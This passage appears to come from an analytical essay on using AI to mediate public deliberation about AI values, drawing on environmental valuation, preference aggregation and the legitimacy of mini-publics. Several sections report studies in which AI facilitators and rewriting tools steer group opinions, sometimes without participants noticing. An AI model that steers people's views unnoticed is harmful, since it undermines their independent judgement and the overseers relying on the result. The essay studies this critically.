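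The test put the agents at a disadvantage because they knew just five facts about each person, and their debate was much more limited than the real session, which had experts and moderators. Agents with more information might do better, although longer notes did not help on Habermolt. When Jang and colleagues told the agents how their respondents had first answered, the final results moved closer to the panel's, but mostly because the agents kept the answers they had been given.

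Agents fitted closely to people's opinions from before a discussion will miss any change that discussion would have produced, while agents fitted loosely may drift towards the model's own leanings. Researchers could fit agents to people's answers from before and after real discussions, such as those from Meta's forums, and test them on a discussion left out of the data. Until such a test succeeds, simulated deliberation is better suited to finding arguments for people to consider, a use that Jang and colleagues also favour.

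### Steering by the mediator

If people do the deliberating and AI only mediates, the AI doesn't have to predict their conclusions, but it can influence them. Language models can change what people believe. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a language model. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

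An AI facilitator can also steer a group without being instructed to persuade anyone. In the charity experiments, the facilitator changed how much money each charity received. According to *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, this happened mainly because the facilitators' summaries often repeated unusual proposals and made them look more formal, so a stray suggestion could become one of the group's main options. Of all these experiments, the charity ones come closest to valuation because the groups divided real money between causes, and the result should worry anyone who plans to have AI run a valuation workshop.

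Rewording can have a similar effect. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that language models added a measurable slant when they improved people's social media posts. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) describes an experiment in which some groups of people and AI agents converged strongly on more abstract and less informative expressions, even though the agents had no special role. People in those groups also resisted the agents' expressions the least, so they might not have noticed the influence.

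Not every study finds that AI assistance changes opinions. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave people an assistant that suggested better ways to phrase their messages in political arguments. The conversations improved, but participants' policy positions stayed the same.

The evidence on the Habermas Machine is less conclusive. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, opinions shifted in a consistent direction across groups on five of nine questions. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39% to 51%. Good arguments may have persuaded people in every group, or the machine may have swayed them, since it wrote every group's statements. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved further towards a position when the machine's statements leaned that way. They found no significant relationship,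 but the estimate was positive, so a modest influence remains possible. The experiment also used a model that is now very old, and a newer one might be more persuasive.

AI can also shape opinions before a discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people who first reflected on an issue with an AI shifted their views by an average of 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.24 in a control group. Their views then shifted less during the group discussion (0.55 points compared with 0.70). According to the paper, the AI may have helped them think the issue through earlier or may have steered them.

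Using more groups would not remove a bias that comes from the mediator. In the earlier example, 95 people in groups of about 12 gave answers that carried as much information as 22 independent opinions. The standard error, or typical sampling error, of a result near 50% would be about 11 percentage points. With 100 times as many people, it would fall to about one point. If the same AI mediated every group and pushed support up by five points, the bias could easily go unnoticed in the small study. The large study's result would still be about five points too high, but its small standard error would make it look reliable. Human facilitators have biases too, but different facilitators' biases will partly cancel out.

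### An AI that helps write its own value target

Mediator bias matters more if a developer trains a model on the result. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) hoped for a beneficial cycle in which better AI improves public deliberation and deliberation keeps AI aligned with what people want. The same cycle could preserve a model's errors. For example, a model that leans towards caution may draft cautious statements for people to rank, and a developer may then train the next mediator on the winning statements.

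A simple invented model shows when this becomes serious. Let *b* be the model's slant, in percentage points away from what people would have concluded with an unbiased mediator. Let *s* be the share of that slant that passes through the deliberation into the next model, and let *e* be the new slant that training adds each time:

*b*(next) = *s* × *b*(now) + *e*

If *s* is less than one, the slant eventually settles at *e* / (1 − *s*). Suppose training adds two points each time. The total settles at 2.5 points if people correct most of the mediator's slant and only 20% passes through, but reaches 10 points if 80% passes through. The cycle is therefore fairly safe if participants do correct the mediator, but the low rate of revisions on Habermolt suggests they may not.

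The Habermas Machine gives participants more control because they have to rank and criticise its statements before it finishes. But they can only rank statements that the machine has written and selected. If an idea is missing from these statements, participants have to notice and ask for it in their critiques.

A developer could avoid this circularity by using another company's model as the mediator, but this may not help much if models share the same habits. Opinions from agents that users ran outside Habermolt, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as alike as those from the site's own agents. A better check would be to give groups the same question and randomly assign each group to one of several AI mediators or to a trained human facilitator. If the conclusions depended on the mediator, the developer could not treat any one of them as the public's view. The developer would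 have to pay for some human-led groups, but far fewer than if people led them all.

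## Whether findings from environmental valuation carry over to AI

Using studies of how people value marshes and geese to advise AI developers is an argument by analogy. It works only if questions about how a model should behave share the features that make discussion useful in valuing nature. Advocates of deliberative valuation rely mainly on three such features: most people have never thought about the good being valued, everyone has to live with the result, and the choice is partly moral.

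### Unfamiliar, shared and moral questions

Questions about AI vary widely on all three. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Question about a model | Unfamiliar? | Consequences for others? | Moral? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long should its answers be? | No | No | Hardly |
| Should it point out a user's mistakes without being asked? | No | Few | Partly |
| Should it write political messages for anyone who asks? | Partly | Yes | Yes |
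| Should it report a user who seems to be committing fraud? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Regular users know from experience whether long answers annoy them, much as the British anglers knew the sea, but hardly anyone has used a model that reports its users. Choices about training data, or about what a system should optimise, are even further from people's experience. Bachmann and colleagues expect public decisions about these to require deliberation, because few of the people affected are experts in machine learning.

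A council has to make one decision about a marsh for all its neighbours, but an AI developer can often let users choose their own settings. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that disagreement does little harm when an AI system hardly affects anyone but its user, since people can each run a system that suits them. Disagreement becomes dangerous when the systems seriously harm others. A group therefore doesn't need to agree on how long answers should be, but it may need to agree on how AI systems handle political messages.

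The moral problem in AI closely resembles the one in environmental valuation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a developer asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes. Adding up their answers may fairly measure the users' immediate enjoyment, but it leaves out the law and the claims of copyright holders. In Sagoff's terms, the users have answered as consumers. Discussion might reveal the missing claims, but so might a different question or a different aggregation rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving copyright holders a veto.

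The analogy is therefore strongest for questions like those in the last two rows of the table. A poll or a settings menu is enough to decide how long answers should be.

### Agreed standards instead of summed preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to more than careless polling. They think most alignment research wrongly treats preferences as the thing to align AI with. For groups of people, the usual theoretical defence of this approach is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, that the AI system's do too, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. The system must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities:

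*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*x*)

Cost-benefit analysis has the same form, with willingness to pay in place of utility, and it faces similar objections about putting all values on one scale and comparing one person's gain with another's.

Developers don't calculate this sum in practice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2024 result that training a reward model on many people's choices amounts to a Borda count, a points rule that ignores how strongly people feel. The researchers used the same kind of rule at Palavas.

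Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that each AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. They note that developers already do something like this without describing it that way. Raters usually judge an answer against a standard, by asking whether it is helpful or harmful, and their judgement may differ from what they want for themselves.

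*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) also starts from disagreement. Even someone who had discovered the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone else of it, so building it into AI would mean imposing it on them. Gabriel concludes that the task is to find fair principles, and considers three ways to do so. One is to look for principles that people already support for different reasons, such as human rights. Another is to ask what principles people would choose if they did not know who they were (Rawls's "veil of ignorance"). The last is to combine people's views through voting or democratic discussion.

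Only democratic discussion requires people to meet. Gabriel sees a particular advantage in democratic processes because people actively endorse the principles and so make them binding. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also accept norms that people *would* agree on, partly because this avoids the effort of negotiating. Both works favor agreement over adding up preferences, but neither provides evidence that a small meeting is the best way to reach agreement.

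### Prices and principles

Members of a panel may agree that a model should be "fair" without agreeing on what that means, a problem village residents avoid when they agree on a fair price of €15. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines that found growing agreement on five principles, including transparency and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what they meant and how to apply them. One person may think fairness only rules out biased decisions, while another thinks it also covers who profits from AI.

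Here people accept the same word but expect different actions, whereas in Lo's workable agreement they accept the same action for different reasons. The New Hampshire panels reached consensus on numerical weights, so their success is weak evidence that an AI panel could agree on principles with any definite content. A developer could check by giving the panel's members specific cases afterwards and seeing whether they apply the principle the same way.

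A price also serves a much simpler purpose than a principle for a model. Once the council has decided what to charge for the marsh, it doesn't need to know why the residents chose that figure. A principle has to guide a model's answers to requests that nobody on the panel imagined. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that the usual ways of recording values are badly suited to this. A preference ranking can show that someone puts honesty first but not that they value it because it makes trust possible. It also doesn't separate lasting values from addiction or social pressure. Written principles can include reasons but don't have to, and a political slogan can pass for a value. Developers then have to keep patching vague principles that fail in new situations.

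Edelman and colleagues call for "thick models of value", which would record what a value is for and how it relates to other values and shared norms. For example, an assistant could then recognise that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy, not just the longest possible life. They acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical.

If they are right, reasons matter more to an AI developer than to a government that only needs a total for a cost-benefit test. Discussion is therefore more attractive for AI than it would seem from the valuation studies alone, because people who disagree have to explain themselves. But a developer can also collect reasons through interviews or written explanations, as Grounded Constitutional AI does. The advantage of a meeting is that other participants can challenge those reasons.

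### A worldwide public

The Greek survey concerned about 14,000 households around one gulf, whereas a widely used AI model affects people in many places. Gabriel compares advanced AI to the internet, whose original design still shapes how it works everywhere despite national attempts to control it, and therefore looks for principles with global support. People in most societies accept rights against violence, but these rights leave open many questions about how a model should behave. Rights to goods such as health care would give developers more guidance but have less support.

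A valuation workshop would be hard to scale up to a worldwide public. A panel of 95 people couldn't include even one person from every country, and its members would need interpreters to talk to each other. Separate national panels would be easier to run, but the developer would need a rule for combining their conclusions.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose many AI systems with different standards, which would partly solve this problem. A hospital's model could follow standards agreed by its patients and staff, who are a defined group much like the people around a marsh. The proposal wouldn't help with a general assistant that anyone can use, or with uses that harm people elsewhere.

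### Weighing honesty, kindness and caution

People who are asked to pay for something also have to consider what they would give up, which most questions about AI don't require. A household that gives €50 to a marsh can't spend it on anything else, but someone can agree with a principle without losing anything. They can ask for a model that is as honest, kind and cautious as possible without noticing that these aims conflict. Panel members also lose little from an overly strict rule unless they use the model themselves. In this respect they are more like the mock jurors, who decided what somebody else should pay, than the divers, who considered their own donations.

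A developer can restore some of this discipline by asking people how much weight they give one value relative to another. Suppose three people answer as follows, where 2 means that the first value named counts twice as much as the second.

| | Honesty to kindness | Kindness to caution | Honesty to caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person 1** | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Person 2** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Person 3** | 2 | 2 | 4 |
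| **Median** | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each person is consistent, because their first two answers multiply to give the last. The medians are not. If honesty counts twice as much as kindness and kindness twice as much as caution, honesty should count four times as much as caution:

2 × 2 = 4, but the median is 2

If caution has a weight of 1 and honesty a weight of 2, as the last column requires, kindness must have a weight of 1 to match the first column but 2 to match the middle one. No model could therefore follow all three medians, and a developer who used only two would get different behaviour depending on which two.

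This problem first came up in an environmental example. In *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs*, Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues (2016) describe three voters who compare the harm from burning gasoline, creating landfill trash and clearing forest. Each voter's judgments are consistent, but their median judgments are not. The medians rate clearing a unit of forest as bad as burning 200 gallons of gasoline, and burning a gallon as bad as creating two bags of trash. Clearing a unit of forest should therefore be as bad as creating 400 bags, but the median for that comparison is 300.

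Conitzer and colleagues' solution is to choose the consistent set of trade-offs that departs least from people's answers. How they measure the departure matters. If they simply subtract one number from another, the comparisons with the largest numbers dominate. Measuring forest in square centimetres instead of square metres then changes the answer for gasoline and trash from 1.5 bags per gallon to 2, although nobody has changed their mind. Conitzer and colleagues favour logarithms, which avoid this. For each possible set of trade-offs *t*, their rule adds up the following distance over every person *i* and every comparison, and picks the set with the lowest total:

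|log *t* − log *t*ᵢ|

For honesty, kindness and caution, this rule guarantees a consistent result but doesn't settle on one. Each person's own set of answers gets the same total, as do many compromises between them. Such ties are less likely with many people and varied answers. A simpler method is the geometric mean, which for three people is the cube root of their answers multiplied together:

Honesty to kindness: ∛(2 × 1 × 2) ≈ 1.59

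Kindness to caution: ∛(1 × 2 × 2) ≈ 1.59

Honesty to caution: ∛(2 × 2 × 4) ≈ 2.52

These geometric means are consistent, since 1.59 × 1.59 is about 2.52, and they always will be if each person's answers are consistent. But one person can move the result by exaggerating. If person 3 said that honesty counts 200 times as much as kindness, the geometric mean for that comparison would rise to about 7.4, while the median would stay at 2.

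A group that discusses the question and agrees on a single set of weights, such as 4 for honesty, 2 for kindness and 1 for caution, also avoids the problem, because all three ratios come from the same three numbers and can't conflict. But this consistency comes from the format rather than the discussion, so the example is a good reason to poll carefully and only a weak reason to have people deliberate. A survey could ask each person to divide 100 points between the three values, and the average points would be consistent too. If a group voted on each ratio separately, the inconsistency could return, because a majority vote on a single number tends to end up at the median.

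Discussion could still help people understand the question. When a user asks for an opinion on a bad poem, it is unclear what it means for honesty to count twice as much as kindness, and three people who answer "2" may each have a different reply in mind.

### From the target to the trained model

If residents agree on €15 each and everyone pays, the council gets exactly what the group decided, but a developer can only train a model to approximate a value target. Gabriel doubts that developers can solve the technical problem first and then load in whatever values they like. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a numerical reward. This suits moral theories that aim to maximise something but fits less easily with rights, which forbid certain acts whatever the benefit. If Gabriel is right, training might preserve a panel's weights better than its absolute bans.

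Part of this worry is now out of date. Gabriel wrote in 2020 that most AI systems were far from being able to understand a moral reason. Language models can now discuss reasons at length, but a model that can explain a principle may still fail to act on it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn that reward models learn from judgements made in particular contexts and are unlikely to generalise well beyond them.

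These losses limit how much a better target helps. Suppose a poll suggests that a model should point out half of users' mistakes without being asked, while a deliberating panel says 60%. If training typically misses its target by 15 percentage points in either direction, the model trained on the panel's answer could easily end up further from 60% than the one trained on the poll's. Developers can't learn from the valuation experiments when this will happen, because nothing like training comes between a stated value and its use in those experiments.

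### Fair procedures and bad norms

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, reject the assumption behind the argument so far, that a developer should want whatever a fair process produces. They point out that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, and that whether a process is legitimate is a separate question from whether its norms are good. They think the agreements that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose could endorse the participants' bad values.

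Kazeev and Phan's evidence comes largely from surveys. About 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. In Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half of respondents said that accepting a bribe on duty is never justifiable. Roughly nine in ten people in four Arab countries say that getting a job through connections is common, but this is weaker evidence, since people can say a practice is common and still resent it.

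One proposal is to set a fixed floor that requires a model to be as competent as possible within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Public preferences would shape the model's behaviour only above that floor.

Much of their case counts more against polling than against deliberation. They observe that people say they want honest AI but reward answers that agree with them, and they defend the floor as what people aspire to when they reflect. This defense is close to the usual argument for deliberation. The surveys on bribery and punishment recorded people's views without discussion, so they can't show whether discussion would have changed those views.

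The floor also leaves many questions open. Kazeev and Phan accept that people can legitimately differ over growth and conservation, or over direct and indirect ways of speaking. Even on honesty, they allow a model to draft a persuasive sales pitch as long as it doesn't invent a testimonial. A developer who adopted their floor would still have to decide, for example, how bluntly a model should criticise a bad poem.

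A possible reply comes from Heidari and Mohseni's (2026) paper on research priorities, *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*. They argue that people shouldn't let even an AI that understood human values perfectly choose which questions scientists study, because communities settle what matters through deliberation rather than discovering it as a fixed fact. Similarly, an AI's prediction of an election wouldn't replace the vote, even if the prediction were certain.

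If this is also true of a model's values, simulated deliberation can't replace actual deliberation, however accurate it becomes. The hypothetical agreements that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would accept are open to the same objection. But the reply is a stronger argument about who should decide than about whether the decision will be good, since even a fairly elected parliament can pass an unjust law. Heidari and Mohseni themselves want people's decisions to remain open to challenge, which makes most sense if a community can get its values wrong.

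A developer could combine the two positions by setting a narrow floor and letting the public deliberate about the rest. Someone would still have to choose the floor, and Kazeev and Phan suggest publishing each version with its reasons so that the people affected can contest it. Heidari and Mohseni accept that full deliberation takes a lot of resources and would keep it for important decisions.

### People outside the room

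A *mini-public* is a small group of citizens, often randomly selected, who deliberate on behalf of a larger public. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that the rest of the public has no good reason to defer to it. Goldberg (2021) explains her argument in *Just Advisory and Maximally Representative*. Members may start out like the rest of the population, but discussion changes their minds, and people who weren't there can't know whether they would have changed theirs.

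Discussion is only worthwhile when it changes the result, but that is also when outsiders are least likely to recognise the result as their own. This is awkward for anyone who favours deliberation over polling, because poll respondents haven't taken part in a discussion that the rest of the public missed.

Goldberg tested outsiders' views by having 167 students in Stuttgart rate hypothetical forums that varied in features such as size, recruitment and power. On average, the students rated how justified a forum was at 4.55 on a scale from 1 to 7. Random selection raised the rating by about half a point compared with letting people volunteer. The students also preferred large groups and face-to-face meetings. They liked binding decisions least, and preferred to have politicians and officials work through a forum's advice. They gave higher ratings to forums whose conclusions they agreed with,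 but this mattered less than a forum's size and power.

Social science students are not typical of the public, but a larger study found similar results. Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger (2024), in *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?*, ran identical survey experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland. In all three countries, people found mini-publics moderately attractive but were very reluctant to give them binding power. The fewer than 5% who had taken part in one were more open to giving mini-publics power, though people who already favour mini-publics may be more likely to join one.

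Other studies also find that mini-publics can help, but they differ on how much people trust them. In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) surveyed 1,309 people in Ireland and varied whether the government followed the group's advice. They found that mini-publics made decisions seem more legitimate to the wider public. A similar experiment by Germann, in *Mini-publics, lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs*, also found a substantial benefit, but even minor biases in a group's membership mattered. This is a serious problem for AI panels, since few of the people invited tend to turn up. In *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?*, Már and Gastil asked about real mini-publics in three US states and found that respondents were on average uncertain or leaned towards distrust.

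Perlaviciute, Gorter and Muinos, in *Unveiling citizens’ perspective on citizen assemblies among participants and non-participants*, found that decision-making power was not the main reason people accepted a Dutch assembly on energy, and they suggest that dialogue may matter more. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) reports a related result from an experiment with AI-supported decisions. People's willingness to abide by an outcome depended less on whether they agreed with it than on whether it seemed justified and transparent. They wanted to see how others had voted, read the reasons in participants' own words and have a chance to vote again, all of which a developer could offer with a poll.

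AI companies currently treat public input as advice, which is what most people in these surveys seem to want. But the surveys of mini-publics concern government, where advice usually goes to elected politicians or people who answer to them. Voters can remove a politician who ignores a citizens' assembly, but not the employees who decide which of a panel's recommendations go into a model's constitution. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) warns that people may reject AI systems that work well if they can't see who wrote the rules or get a credible review of a decision. People who are content with an advisory panel in politics may therefore want a stronger one when it advises a company.
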